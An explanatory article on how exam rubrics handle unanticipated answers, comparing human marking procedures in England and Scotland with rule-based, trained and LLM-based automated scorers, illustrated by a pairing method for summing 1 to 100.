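# Scoring rubrics, automated marking and answers nobody anticipated: who has the final word?

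## What is a scoring rubric, and when does an answer fall outside it?

A scoring rubric is a set of written criteria for marking answers to an exam question. British exam boards call it a mark scheme. In a large public examination, one senior expert, the principal examiner, is responsible for a paper's rubric and decides how to interpret it, while hundreds of markers apply it to many thousands of answers. Software now marks some answers too. The results can decide whether a candidate gets a qualification or a university place.

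Examiners write the rubric before anyone sits the paper, so they have to guess what candidates will write. Trying the questions out in advance would improve the guess, but examiners in England write new papers for each session and almost never do this, as Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual. Sooner or later a candidate gives an answer that the rubric's author did not plan for, and it still needs a mark.

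The mark an answer should get depends on what rubrics are for. In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008) studied 1,913 questions from the GCSE, the exam most pupils in England take at 16. They wrote that candidates should get credit "when, and only when" they show evidence that they can do what the examiners want to see. A rubric can therefore fail either by withholding marks from a good answer or by giving them to a poor one.

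### Points and levels

Multiple-choice questions need hardly any rubric, because marking them only means checking each answer against a key. When candidates write their own answers, examiners mostly use one of two forms of rubric.

A points-based rubric lists creditworthy elements and the marks each one earns, and the marker adds up the marks for those that appear in the answer. Pollitt and colleagues give the example of a four-mark geography question on how glaciers wear away the land. Its rubric listed nine points, including that the ice contains rocks, the glacier moves, gravity plays a part, fragments scrape the land and the surface becomes smooth. Any four earned full marks. The researchers wrote an answer that would earn full marks under this rubric: "Gravity makes the glacier move slowly, and over time it smoothes the surface." But it leaves out the rocks scraping the ground, which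 is the mechanism the question asked about. Because the rubric gives every point equal weight, a marker cannot require an answer to include that one.

Lists can also give too little credit. *Mark schemes*, a training video from AQA, an English exam board, describes a rubric under which a candidate would get only one mark for writing that Jesus rose into heaven and met God there. The rubric's author had put these two separate points in one bullet.

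A levels-based rubric describes grades of quality instead, and suits essays and other open tasks. In *Return of the mark scheme*, Spalding gives a sample pair in which the top level is for an "informed argument" with breadth and balance, and the bottom one is for "simple statements showing limited range of knowledge". The marker picks the level that fits the answer best, then settles on an exact mark within it. The best fit can be unclear because real answers are uneven. Pollitt and colleagues discuss a question on eroding cliffs whose levels mixed two qualities, detail about a real place and explanation of causes or effects. An answer with rich local detail and weak explanation fits the upper level on one quality and the lower level on the other, and the researchers expected markers to differ in how they resolved this. An answer nearly always fits somewhere in a levels-based rubric, but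 it may fit two levels.

### The sum from 1 to 100

Suppose a question worth three marks asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A points-based rubric gives one mark for stating the formula n(n+1)/2, one for substituting 100 for n, and one for the answer, 5050.

A candidate pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99, 3 with 98 and so on, notices that there are 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and writes 50 × 101 = 5050 without stating a formula.

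| The rubric asks for | The candidate wrote | Read literally | Read for its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula n(n+1)/2 | The pairing of 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on | 0 | 1 |
| Substitution of n = 100 | 50 × 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 5050 | 5050 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **3** |

Her working derives the formula for the single case n = 100, where it gives 100 × 101 ÷ 2, or 50 × 101. The first two marks are presumably for a sound general method and its correct application, and a marker who considers that purpose will find both in her answer. The literal reading is still reasonable, because she did not state the formula and so had nothing on the page to substitute into.

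### Four kinds of unanticipated answer

An answer is unanticipated if the rubric's wording does not determine its mark, or gives it a mark the rubric's author would reject. An answer can be new and still be covered by the rubric. AQA's *Mathematics*, another training video, includes a question on how much water a small town drinks in a month. Its rubric accepts any stated assumption from 1 to 10 litres a day per person and any population from 1,000 to 100,000. Candidates can produce combinations that no examiner pictured, and the rubric covers them all. In the glacier sentence, by contrast, every phrase was on the list, but the total is still wrong.

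Pollitt and colleagues call all the possible answers to a question its "outcome space". They classify these answers by whether they are good or poor, whether examiners expected them, and whether candidates gave them. The researchers most want to reduce the number of good answers that candidates give but examiners didn't expect, a group AQA calls "worrying". Answers can fall into this group in at least four ways.

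The mildest case is a right answer in unexpected words or an unexpected format. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues brought experienced examiners together to discuss biology and English answers they had marked differently. One biology candidate had written "mindset" where the rubric had "psychological effects". Some examiners accepted this and others did not, and one thought the whole answer could score 2 or 4 depending on that word. Williamson points out that even when the rubric's answer is just "oxygen", somebody has to decide whether to accept misspellings or the chemical symbol.

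A candidate may also reach the right answer by another method, such as pairing 1 with 100. AQA is generous about this in mathematics. A candidate who multiplies by repeated addition can earn method marks, provided the intention is clear and the method could lead to a valid solution. Marking is harder when a method works but the examiner can learn little from it about what the candidate understands. Someone who added all hundred numbers one at a time would also reach 5050, and an examiner looking for a general method might reasonably hesitate to award the first mark.

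It is more serious when the rubric's author overlooks or wrongly excludes a defensible answer, because the rubric is then at fault. In one GCSE paper, students had to name a hardwood commonly used to make children's toys, and the rubric allowed only beech. Pollitt and colleagues found that the toy industry's own guidance for GCSE students recommended elm and cherry as well. In a well-known case from October 1980, about 830,000 American school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admission test. One question required them to join two pyramids at a triangular face and count the faces of the new solid. The answer key gave seven, because the pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. But two pairs of the remaining faces line up and merge, which leaves five, as Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old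 in Florida, had answered five and lost the mark. According to TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, he built a model to prove his case. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, accepted his answer and changed almost 250,000 scores, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*.

Finally, some answers are too odd or unclear to place. In one genetics answer that Morin and colleagues discuss, examiners could not tell whether the candidate had written F, for the dominant form of a gene, or f, for the recessive form. The mark depended on the letter, and examiners' marks ranged from 0 to 2. Another candidate wrote a long unpunctuated sentence in which the substance that "travels to the liver" could have been glycogen (the right answer), glucose or insulin.

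Adding elm and cherry to the list fixes the beech question, but redrafting a rubric cannot reveal which letter a candidate meant. Morin and colleagues distinguish inferential uncertainty, when markers cannot tell what the candidate meant, from definitional uncertainty, when they cannot tell what the rubric counts as good. Of the 64 biology answers, 51 showed inferential uncertainty and 15 showed definitional uncertainty. Of the 56 English answers, 35 showed inferential uncertainty and 48 showed definitional uncertainty (many showed both). The researchers picked these answers because examiners had disagreed about them, so the figures don't show how often such uncertainty arises in ordinary marking, but they do suggest that its usual source varies by subject.

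### How two markers can agree and both be wrong

Whether the pairing candidate deserves one mark or three depends on the construct, the knowledge or skill an assessment is meant to measure. If the examiners wanted to test recall of a formula, one mark is defensible, although the question should then have asked for the formula. If they wanted to test whether candidates can sum a long run of numbers by a sound method, she has shown that she can, arguably better than someone who recited n(n+1)/2 from memory.

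Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a mark as a measure of the construct. Pollitt and colleagues take their account of it from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity concerns the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. On that account, a test can support some conclusions about a candidate but not others, so it is never valid in itself.

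Reliability, a narrower idea, is how far the same work would get the same mark from another marker or on another occasion. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, illustrate the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Markers will agree almost perfectly on the scores, but the scores will give very little information about how well a pupil writes.

Two markers who both read the rubric literally would each award the pairing answer one mark. They would agree perfectly, but if the construct is the ability to sum the series, both would be wrong by two marks. A third literal marker would make the mark look more certain without making it more accurate.

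The usual statistics will not expose the error either. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from stable differences between candidates:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A candidate's "true score", in the technical sense, is the average mark she would get over many repeated markings, whether or not she deserves it. Under literal marking, every candidate who uses pairing loses two marks every time, so the loss becomes part of her true score. Reliability could therefore be 1, its maximum, even if the rubric gave the same group of people lower marks than they deserved year after year.

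Something close to this happened on the SAT in 1982. A question asked how many revolutions a small circle makes as it rolls once around a circle with three times its circumference. The key said 3, which would be correct for the same distance along a straight line. Rolling around the large circle adds one more turn, so the answer is 4, which was not among the options. *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (Education Week, 1982) reported that the College Board had admitted the error. Multiple-choice scoring is about as consistent as marking gets, but here it consistently rewarded a wrong answer. In the earlier pyramid question, a student found the error by seeing that the faces lined up. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined data from almost 830,000 test-takers and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue that the key was wrong.

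### Text, intention and expertise

Markers who depart from the literal reading of a rubric need some authority to justify their decision. That authority could be the rubric's text, its author's intention, or the judgement of the expert marking the answer. On ordinary answers all three lead to the same mark, so markers don't have to choose between them.

Applying a mark scheme's wording strictly gives candidates some protection against gaining or losing marks because of who marks their work. In its *GCSE Mathematics Specimen Assessment Materials*, the Welsh exam board WJEC requires markers to apply the scheme "precisely" and make "no departure" from it. But the same page lists abbreviations that include "oe", for "or equivalent", and "bod", for "benefit of doubt". Deciding what is equivalent takes judgement, so even a strict board leaves some to its markers. AQA acknowledges that its examiners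 sometimes refuse credit to work that seems to deserve it, because the scheme has no place for it and they have 200,000 scripts to mark consistently.

To appeal to a rubric's intention, a marker has to work out what each mark was for. Some rubrics state this. Pollitt and colleagues praise one on renewable energy that gave the "bottom line" of an acceptable definition, that the source doesn't run out, and left markers to recognise it however it was worded. The rubric for the sum could do the same, with one mark for a method that could lead to the total, one for applying it to all hundred numbers, and one for 5050. The candidate who used pairing would then get three marks on a literal reading, and the conflict would disappear. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2024) for GCSE mathematics achieves much the same result with a general rule that, where a method is not explicitly covered, markers should apply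 the same principles, credit anything valid, and ask a senior examiner if in doubt.

The intended answer can't always be the standard, because question writers make mistakes. The rolling-circle question was meant to have the answer 3, and only knowledge of the subject could overrule that. This is the strongest argument for giving authority to the expert reader. But experts can disagree, as experienced examiners did over the "mindset" answer. When an answer calls for judgement, examiners can name a definitive mark, usually the principal examiner's. That mark is definitive because of who gave it, and Williamson notes that it has a different status from an objectively correct one.

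After ETS had rescored the test containing the pyramid question, Lawrence Denenberg, a graduate student in applied mathematics at Harvard, found a third answer. Placing one pyramid inside the other gives eight faces, and eight was among the options. An ETS official conceded to The Harvard Crimson that nothing in the question required candidates to treat the shapes as solid, and James Braswell, the ETS spokesman, agreed that Denenberg's answer was correct. The wording allowed the answer and the experts endorsed it, but ETS still refused to give credit because the test was meant for "the general student" and not for mathematicians. That argument has some merit, since a 16-year-old who chose eight had probably miscounted rather than reasoned as Denenberg did. But the answer sheet could not show which, and any student who had reasoned that way lost the point.

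## Who decides when a human marker meets an answer the rubric does not cover?

In a large public exam, the marker who opens the script makes the first decision, which is whether the rubric covers the answer. A marker who notices that it doesn't asks a team leader, and the principal examiner has the final say. Scotland's national exam board, Qualifications Scotland (formerly the Scottish Qualifications Authority, or SQA), has set out each step in writing. It calls the rubric "marking instructions" and the principal examiner the "principal assessor".

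### Revising the rubric against real answers

Suppose the sum from 1 to 100 had appeared in a Scottish exam paper in 2025, with a rubric that mentioned only the formula. The senior examiners' first chance to fix the rubric would have come at a standardisation event, after the exam and before marking began. Standardisation trains and checks markers so that they apply a rubric in the same way. SQA's *Appointee Procedural Handbook* (2025) describes how it worked for on-screen marking.

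The day before the event, senior examiners could read some scanned scripts alongside the draft rubric. SQA paid each of them for three hours to mark some scripts provisionally and note any answers the draft did not seem to cover. At the event they discussed these problems and finalised the rubric. The principal examiner, in consultation with an SQA manager, made the final decision on how to interpret it, which mattered most when the team could not agree. A second group of team leaders often joined later. Like ordinary markers, they had not heard the discussion. They read the rubric and the senior team's marks and noted anything they couldn't follow.

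If one of the scanned scripts had contained the pairing method, the team could have added it to the rubric. SQA asked the team to look out for unusual methods, since a few schools might have taught them. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), a finalised rubric, covers five methods for a question that asks for the angle between two lines. It sets out two main methods and shows how to mark three more, including one in which the candidate turns the gradients into vectors.

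The same team chose the scripts used to train and test the markers. A marker usually began with four practice scripts, with explanations of the marks, and then had to mark five out of eight "qualification" scripts closely enough to the senior team's marks. After that, the software inserted about one pre-marked "seeded" script for every 20, without identifying it to the marker. For all these scripts, SQA advised the team to pick common answers and avoid "unique or very uncommon candidate responses". This is sensible, because an unusual script is a poor test of the ordinary standard, but it means that a marker could pass every check without having marked an answer outside the rubric.

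### From matching to judgement

Whether a marker notices such an answer depends partly on how closely they are reading. In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) asked six experienced examiners for a mathematics paper and six for a business studies paper to think aloud while marking. Each examiner first marked three sets of scripts silently, to get used to the paper, and then talked through a fourth set of five. The researchers found four main marking strategies, along with a routine check that an apparently blank space really is blank.

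In matching, the examiner compares a number, letter or word in a fixed place with the one in the rubric. One mathematics examiner saw 61.49 where the correct answer was £69.70 and moved on. In scanning, the examiner searches the whole answer space for a particular detail. A business studies examiner was looking for "Rea Aitkin, chairman" and gave two marks as soon as they found it.

Evaluating takes more thought. The examiner considers what the candidate's words mean and whether they are accurate, drawing on the rubric, knowledge of the subject and experience of teaching and marking. When scrutinising, the examiner goes further and tries to reconstruct the candidate's reasoning and find out whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or a valid alternative. One candidate had named a Miss Singh as a decision-maker, which the examiner found unusual. The examiner checked, saw that she was the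 finance director, reasoned that finance directors sometimes have a key influence on decisions, and gave two marks. According to *What goes through a marker's mind?*, a related Cambridge Assessment paper, examiners scrutinise only when they have not predicted the answer.

A marker would use all four on the pairing answer. The marker finds 5050 by matching and gives one mark. The marker then scans for n(n+1)/2 and doesn't find it, and stopping there would leave the candidate with one mark out of three. To give the other two, the marker has to work out why the candidate multiplied 50 by 101 and see that it was deliberate. Long answers need the same kind of work, because the marker has to follow an argument and can't rely on a word in a fixed place.

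Suto and Greatorex relate these strategies to a psychological theory that separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Matching is fast, and scrutinising uses both. With practice, examiners may come to do quickly what they first did slowly, and several of those interviewed worried that some colleagues switched too early. Williamson notes that some psychologists reject this division and regard slow judgement as a collection of quick ones. The four strategies don't depend on the theory. *What goes through an examiner's mind?* (Suto and Greatorex, 2007) compared the recordings with later interviews and found that examiners in both subjects described all four. The study had too few examiners and scripts to show how often markers match when they ought to scrutinise.

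Markers also have a practical reason to hurry. SQA released on-screen scripts first come, first served, and warned markers that they might not get their full allocation. A marker who spent ten minutes on an answer with unusual working could end up with fewer scripts to mark.

### Passing the question up

Qualifications Scotland tells mathematics markers that if the rubric doesn't cover an answer and they are uncertain how to assess it, "you must seek guidance from your team leader". Its *2026 Computing Science Higher Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2026) includes the same rule and states that the sample code for a programming question "will not be the only valid response". Pearson tells examiners to consult a senior examiner when in doubt about applying its marking grid. City & Guilds' *Marker*, a job description, requires markers to highlight answers that seem to deserve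 marks but fall outside the scheme.

A Scottish marker working on screen in 2025 could message the team leader or flag the script as "answer outside of guidance". The marker acted on the team leader's advice and then submitted the mark, and the team leader could take a hard case to the principal examiner. Paper markers enter a mark before they get advice. Qualifications Scotland's *National Qualifications* (2026), its general instructions for paper marking, tells markers with a serious doubt to enter a provisional mark, even if it is zero, and send the script to the principal examiner with a referral form.

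Referring hard cases to senior examiners takes time, but it makes a candidate's mark depend less on who marks the script. If fifty markers each settled the pairing answer alone, some would give one mark and others three. For the same reason, an exam board can't let each marker rewrite the rubric while marking, although some classroom software allows this.

However, the duty applies only to markers who feel uncertain. A marker who is sure the pairing answer is worth one mark has no reason to ask anybody.

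The principal examiner may also rule on an answer after other markers have marked it, but those marks are fairly easy to change. Markers who start on paper scripts before their training meeting must revise their marks to match the final rubric. For on-screen marking, SQA let markers change a submitted mark within 48 hours in the first half of the marking period and within 24 hours in the second. After that, a team leader could return a single question or a whole script for re-marking.

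Finding the affected scripts is harder. When ETS accepted a second answer to the pyramid question, it could apply a new key to the choices candidates had recorded in a standard form, but nobody can do that with handwritten working. A marker may remember last week's pairing answer, but if a colleague gave such an answer one mark without hesitation, nothing on the script shows there was anything to reconsider.

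### Rubrics that help with unlisted answers

A better rubric can spare markers many of these referrals. In Ahmed and Pollitt's *Improving Marking Quality through a Taxonomy of Mark Schemes* (2011), the two researchers classify rubrics by how well they give more marks to better work. They use three separate scales, because a rubric that suits a one-word answer won't suit an essay. An earlier version, in the GCSE study by Pollitt and colleagues, runs from the least helpful type to the most helpful:

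| | One word, a number or a choice | A phrase to several sentences | An essay or other open task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Least helpful** | A single model answer, or no guidance | A single model answer, or no guidance | A perfect answer for comparison |
| | A list of right answers | A list of good answers | One set of levels that mixes several qualities |
| | Lists of right and wrong answers | Lists of good and poor answers | A separate scale for each quality |
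| **Most helpful** | A rule that separates right from wrong | A rule that separates good from poor | One scale that describes quality on this particular task |

Pollitt and colleagues compare three rubrics for defining deforestation, each giving a marker more help with a new answer than the one before. The first gives only "removal of trees". The second adds other acceptable words, such as burning. The third gives one mark for an incomplete definition, such as cutting down a tree, and two for a definition that refers to scale, such as clearing a whole forest. If a candidate writes that loggers stripped an entire valley bare, a marker using either of the first two rubrics has to compare the candidate's words with the listed ones. The third gives the marker a reason to award both marks, because the answer describes large-scale clearance.

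A rule can also cover an alternative method that contains a slip. One question asked for the weekly wage bill for eight mechanics who each work 40 hours at £11 an hour. The rubric showed 440 × 8, then 3,520. Pollitt and colleagues imagine a candidate who works out the total hours first, gets 340 instead of 320, and multiplies by 11 to reach 3,740. The model calculation does not help the marker here. If the rubric had given one mark for a method that combines all three quantities and one for the correct total, this candidate would clearly get the first mark but not the second.

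Scottish mathematics rubrics have a "generic scheme", which states what each mark is for, and beside it an "illustrative scheme", which shows the methods that markers see most often. Markers normally use the illustrative scheme and turn to the generic one when a candidate uses a different method. SQA also advised its senior examiners to list every acceptable answer if a question has only a few, and to state that no others count. If it has many, they should give a few examples and label them as examples.

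Pollitt and colleagues accept that a complete list of acceptable answers probably gives the highest reliability, as long as every marker sticks to it, because markers can disagree about whether an answer satisfies a rule. They also criticise lists that end with "any other relevant answer", because the phrase doesn't help a marker decide what is relevant. If students give many unanticipated answers that the rules can't settle, Pollitt and colleagues blame the question, or its author's prediction of how students would respond.

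The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compares pupils' achievement across dozens of countries, has codes for answers that its rubrics don't list. Scorers give each written answer a two-digit code. The first digit shows how much credit the answer earns, and the second shows what kind of answer it is. For a one-point question, codes such as 10 and 11 stand for particular correct approaches, and codes such as 70 and 71 for particular mistakes. Scorers use 19 for any other correct answer and 79 for any other incorrect one.

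If TIMSS used the sum from 1 to 100, code 10 might stand for the formula, code 11 for pairing and code 70 for an answer of 4950, from a pupil who stopped at 99. A pupil who found some other sound method would get a 19. The scorer still has to judge whether the method is sound, but the code records that it was not on the list. Researchers can count the 19s, read them, and give a common method its own code next time. They can learn less from the 79s, which also include illegible and off-task answers. An ordinary exam mark of three out of three doesn't show whether the pupil used a method the rubric lists.

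### Why new questions bring more surprises

TIMSS also tries out its questions before the main study and reuses many of them in later rounds. High-stakes exams in England, as Williamson notes, generally do neither, so the candidates whose results depend on a question are the first large group to answer it.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a proportion p of candidates give a certain unexpected answer, the chance of seeing it at least once among n scripts is:

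1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one candidate in 50 uses an unexpected but valid method, a trial with 200 pupils has about a 98% chance of revealing it. If only one in 2,000 uses it, the chance falls below 10%, yet about 25 people would use it in an exam with 50,000 candidates. Trials therefore reveal the common surprises, but examiners learn about most of the rare ones only after many people have answered the question. They can apply what they learned if the question is re-used, but they have to start again with a new one.

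*Interpreting the Maths mark scheme* describes a school mathematics test whose developers revised the rubric after studying real pupils' answers during development. By contrast, *Mathematics Paper 1 (Non-Calculator) Marking Instructions*, a Scottish rubric that nobody had standardised on candidates' answers, comes with a warning that teachers may have to agree among themselves how to mark answers it doesn't cover. England's exams fall between these two cases, since examiners revise the rubric using real scripts, but only after the exam and with results day approaching.

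The difficulty of new questions is also hard to judge. Ofqual explains in its 2026 guide for schools that exam boards set grade boundaries after the exam because they need to see how students performed. A lower boundary can make up for a question that turns out to be harder than expected. But the boundary is the same for everyone, so it can't restore the two marks that the pairing candidate lost and others did not.

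### Correct, legitimate and definitive marks

Some answers have only one correct mark. If a candidate ticks the right box in a sound multiple-choice question, anyone who withholds the mark has made an error.

With an essay, however, two careful, experienced examiners might give 13 and 15 out of 20, each with good reasons that fit the rubric. Both marks are legitimate, meaning that a competent marker could reasonably arrive at either. A mark of 6 might not be legitimate, if nobody could defend it from the rubric. Markers have especially wide discretion within a level. *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*, another Cambridge Assessment paper, reports Ahmed and Pollitt's argument that markers find it easier to choose a level than to pick the exact mark inside it.

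If the senior examiners settle on 14 as the essay's definitive mark, the board checks other markers against it and the candidate receives 14, even though 13 and 15 are still reasonable marks.

Exam boards allow for this with a tolerance, which is how far a marker's score may differ from the definitive mark before someone steps in. SQA suggested about 2 to 3% of a paper's total marks, or two to three marks on a 100-mark paper, and more for subjects that need a lot of judgement. It also asked senior examiners to consider how far their own first marks had differed, since ordinary markers would not have had the benefit of their discussion. A marker who gave the pairing answer one mark instead of three could stay within the tolerance for a 100-mark paper, unless the difference exceeded a tighter limit on that question.

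When an essay could be worth anything from 13 to 15, somebody has to choose, and having the principal examiner set 14 as the reference mark is a fair way to hold markers to one standard. Williamson cites two assessment researchers, Baird and Black, who hold that examiners mark according to values that come from their discipline and their ideas about learning and education. On that view, a ruling on an essay is partly a decision about what to value. But whether pairing gives the sum of the first hundred numbers is a matter of mathematics, so a principal examiner who ruled that it doesn't would be wrong, even though every marker would have to follow the ruling.

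### How often human marking goes wrong

The best-known figures for England come from Ofqual's 2018 analysis of marking consistency, which estimated how likely candidates were to receive the grade that definitive marks would have given them. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Many of the differing English grades will have rested on legitimate marks that fell on the other side of a grade boundary, so the lower figure does not mean that almost half the grades were mistakes. The difference may still matter to a candidate who misses a university place by one grade.

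Ofqual based these estimates on seeded scripts. If English boards leave rare answers out of these scripts, as SQA did, the estimates are a poor guide to how markers treat unexpected answers. Markers may agree less on those. Pinot de Moira compared the designs of many levels-based rubrics in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability* and found that most of the variation in reliability came from the peculiarities of individual answers. Redesigning the rubric can therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

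Some marking errors are clerical rather than errors of judgement. Qualifications Scotland tells its paper markers that earlier checks found mistakes in adding up and copying marks, and that "even a small error could make a grade's difference to a candidate". It has no formal stage for checking their addition.

Reviews after results day catch some errors. In the years just before the pandemic, schools in England challenged roughly one in 20 GCSE and A-level grades, and about a fifth of those changed, or around 1% of all grades. These figures don't measure the error rate, because schools tend to challenge grades just below a boundary and nobody looks again at most of the rest. Reviewers in England may correct a marking error but may not replace one legitimate mark with another. The regulator's rules govern candidates' rights to a review.

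Few scripts get a second reading before results day. SQA required team leaders to sample at least one in 20 of each marker's on-screen scripts, and advised them to concentrate on those with middling marks, because markers rarely struggle with very high-scoring or very low-scoring scripts. If a confident marker undervalues the pairing method, the script has about a 5% chance of a second reading at that minimum rate, and less if the candidate did very well on the rest of the paper.

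## What does an automated scorer do with an answer its rubric does not cover?

An automated scorer is any software that marks answers. A human marker who is unsure can ask a team leader, but a scorer marks whatever it receives unless its designers have given it a way to pass an answer on. Williamson describes five ways software can produce a mark, and people exercise judgement at a different point in each.

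| Type of scorer | Where human judgement enters | Does the same answer always get the same mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An expert writes the scoring rules | Yes |
| Statistical model over chosen text features | People choose the features and mark the training answers | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | People mark the training answers | Yes |
| Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | People mark the answers used for fine-tuning | Not necessarily |
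| General language model with the rubric in a prompt | People write the rubric and the prompt | Not necessarily |

A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the model's outputs match the examples. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.

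All five types need typed text, and most candidates in England's exams write by hand. Software must first transcribe their scripts, and it can alter an unusual answer before scoring begins. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to read and grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. The model occasionally corrected students' mistakes while transcribing them, and still did so in under 2% of cases after the researchers told it not to. It also read diagrams poorly. If a candidate showed the pairing method by drawing arcs from 1 to 100 and from 2 to 99, such a system might lose her working.

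### Fixed rules

Suppose an exam board has turned the rubric for the sum from 1 to 100 into three rules, each worth one mark, and the software has a perfect transcription of the pairing answer. The software finds 5050 but not the formula or the substitution, so it gives one mark out of three, as a very literal human marker would.

This is unfair to the candidate but easy to diagnose. Anyone who reads the rules can see why she lost two marks, and every other candidate who used pairing lost the same two. The board can add a rule and rerun the software on all the scripts. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a mark of one looks the same whether the candidate used an unlisted method or no method.

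Looser rules can give method marks to answers that show no method. If the software accepted any multiplication that comes to 5050, the pairing candidate would get her method marks, but so would someone who wrote 5050 × 1. Existing rules can also be too generous. In the GCSE study by Pollitt and colleagues, the glacier sentence left out the rocks scraping the ground, but software that looked for the phrases on the rubric's list would give it full marks.

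### Models trained on marked answers

A statistical model doesn't apply the rubric directly. It learns from answers that people have already marked, and finds the combination of features that best predicts their marks. Designers may choose more than a thousand features, such as word counts and measures of vocabulary. Here is a toy version with three features and invented numbers:

predicted mark = 0.1 + 0.9a + 1.8b + 0.02c

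In this formula, a is 1 if 5050 appears and 0 if it doesn't, b does the same for n(n+1)/2, and c is the number of characters in the answer. A candidate who uses n(n+1)/2 and writes 20 characters gets 3.2, which rounds to 3. The pairing candidate doesn't use n(n+1)/2, so her mark depends on how much she writes. If she writes 15 characters, she gets 1.3, which rounds to 1. If she explains the same method in 90 characters, she gets 2.8, which rounds to 3.

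The length of an answer has nothing to do with whether a student can sum a series. But designers may be tempted to include it as a feature because, as Williamson points out, irrelevant features can bring a model's marks closer to those of human markers. If they do include it, they can at least see that it is there, and a specialist can work out how much each feature added to the mark.

A neural network learns its own features instead of relying on people to choose them. It converts each answer into a long list of numbers and learns, roughly speaking, to put answers that earned similar marks close together. A new answer then gets a mark like those of its neighbours. If the training answers included plenty of pairing solutions, the candidate would probably get three marks if the markers had given those solutions three, or one if they had read the rubric literally. If no training answer used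 pairing, the network might place her answer near full-mark solutions or near answers with correct totals but muddled working, and nobody could tell which in advance.

Rare methods will often be missing from the training answers. If one candidate in 2,000 uses a method, a training set of 1,000 scripts has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. In England's exams, there are also no marked answers to a new question until people have marked some.

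A fine-tuned language model has already learned much about how people express things, so it is more likely to treat "fifty pairs of 101" and "50 lots of 101" as equivalent, even if only one appeared among the marked answers. That should help it score correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. It helps less with a new method, because the model still learns from the markers' decisions which methods deserve credit.

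None of these trained models needs a matching rule to mark an answer. The pairing answer gets a mark from 0 to 3, but that mark doesn't show whether the training data contained a hundred similar answers or none.

### How a prompted LLM extends the rubric

A general LLM can mark answers without any training on marked answers. The user gives the model the question, the rubric and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. This makes LLMs attractive for exams that use new questions every year.

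A capable LLM would probably treat the pairing answer as equivalent to the formula and give it the three marks it deserves. The method is famous, and popular accounts say the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss came up with it as a schoolboy, so the model's training text almost certainly includes descriptions of it.

However, the model in effect added "or another valid method" to the rubric when it gave three marks. An unsure Scottish marker would have asked a team leader, and a TIMSS scorer would have entered code 19. The LLM returns the same 3 it gives a candidate who used the formula, so the exam board doesn't find out that its rubric had a gap or that software filled it.

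The scorer may not treat the same approach consistently in the next script either. Systems commonly send each answer to the model separately, so the mark for one pairing answer does not affect the mark for another. Williamson cites research in which LLMs gave different outputs for identical inputs, even at the setting meant to prevent this. Yu and colleagues found enough variation in o3-mini, an OpenAI model built for multi-step reasoning, that they ran it three times on each answer and kept the result closest to the average. Two candidates who both used pairing could therefore get different marks, with no ruling from a principal examiner to settle which was right.

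A model can also extend a rubric in ways its author would reject. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs mark 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams, using reference solutions and step-by-step rubrics. They examined the 64 answers on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by at least two marks. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the model often gave partial credit that the rubric did not allow. In 20 it was about logical rigour, and the model tended to overlook gaps that the experts penalised. In the other 18, the model had trouble with skipped steps or unusual formatting. Because these were the worst disagreements, they don't show how common each kind of mistake is overall.

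Yu and colleagues saw their grading model deduct points for untidy or nonstandard presentation even when it had correctly identified the solution as valid. A candidate who scattered her pairs around the page might get fewer marks than one who listed them in a column.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for turning exams into tests of AI models. With a rubric, small, cheap LLMs gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without it, scores rose and the models agreed less with each other. An answer outside the rubric may leave a model partly in the position of having no rubric, since the written criteria no longer determine the mark.

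### One sentence in the prompt

Whoever writes the prompt can influence how freely a model departs from the rubric. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project on training a small model to prove theorems, prompts its grader to match the steps of a different but valid method to rubric checkpoints with the "same logical role". Under that instruction, the pairing answer should get all three marks.

*RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, also accepts equivalent ways of reaching each milestone in the rubric, but gives no credit for an alternative step that is incomplete. If the candidate wrote 50 × 101 = 5050 without explaining where the 50 and the 101 came from, she might lose the method marks.

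*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a stricter approach, used in a platform for testing LLMs on mathematics. An LLM writes the marking scheme from an official solution and is instructed to include alternatives only if that solution mentions them. If the official solution used only the formula, the scheme would not include pairing.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compares a strict grading policy with a liberal one that credits valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording. Each policy is reasonable for some exams. In a public exam, the principal examiner should choose between them, but a software developer could easily make that choice without realising it. The prompt at least puts the general policy in writing, which the individual marks do not.

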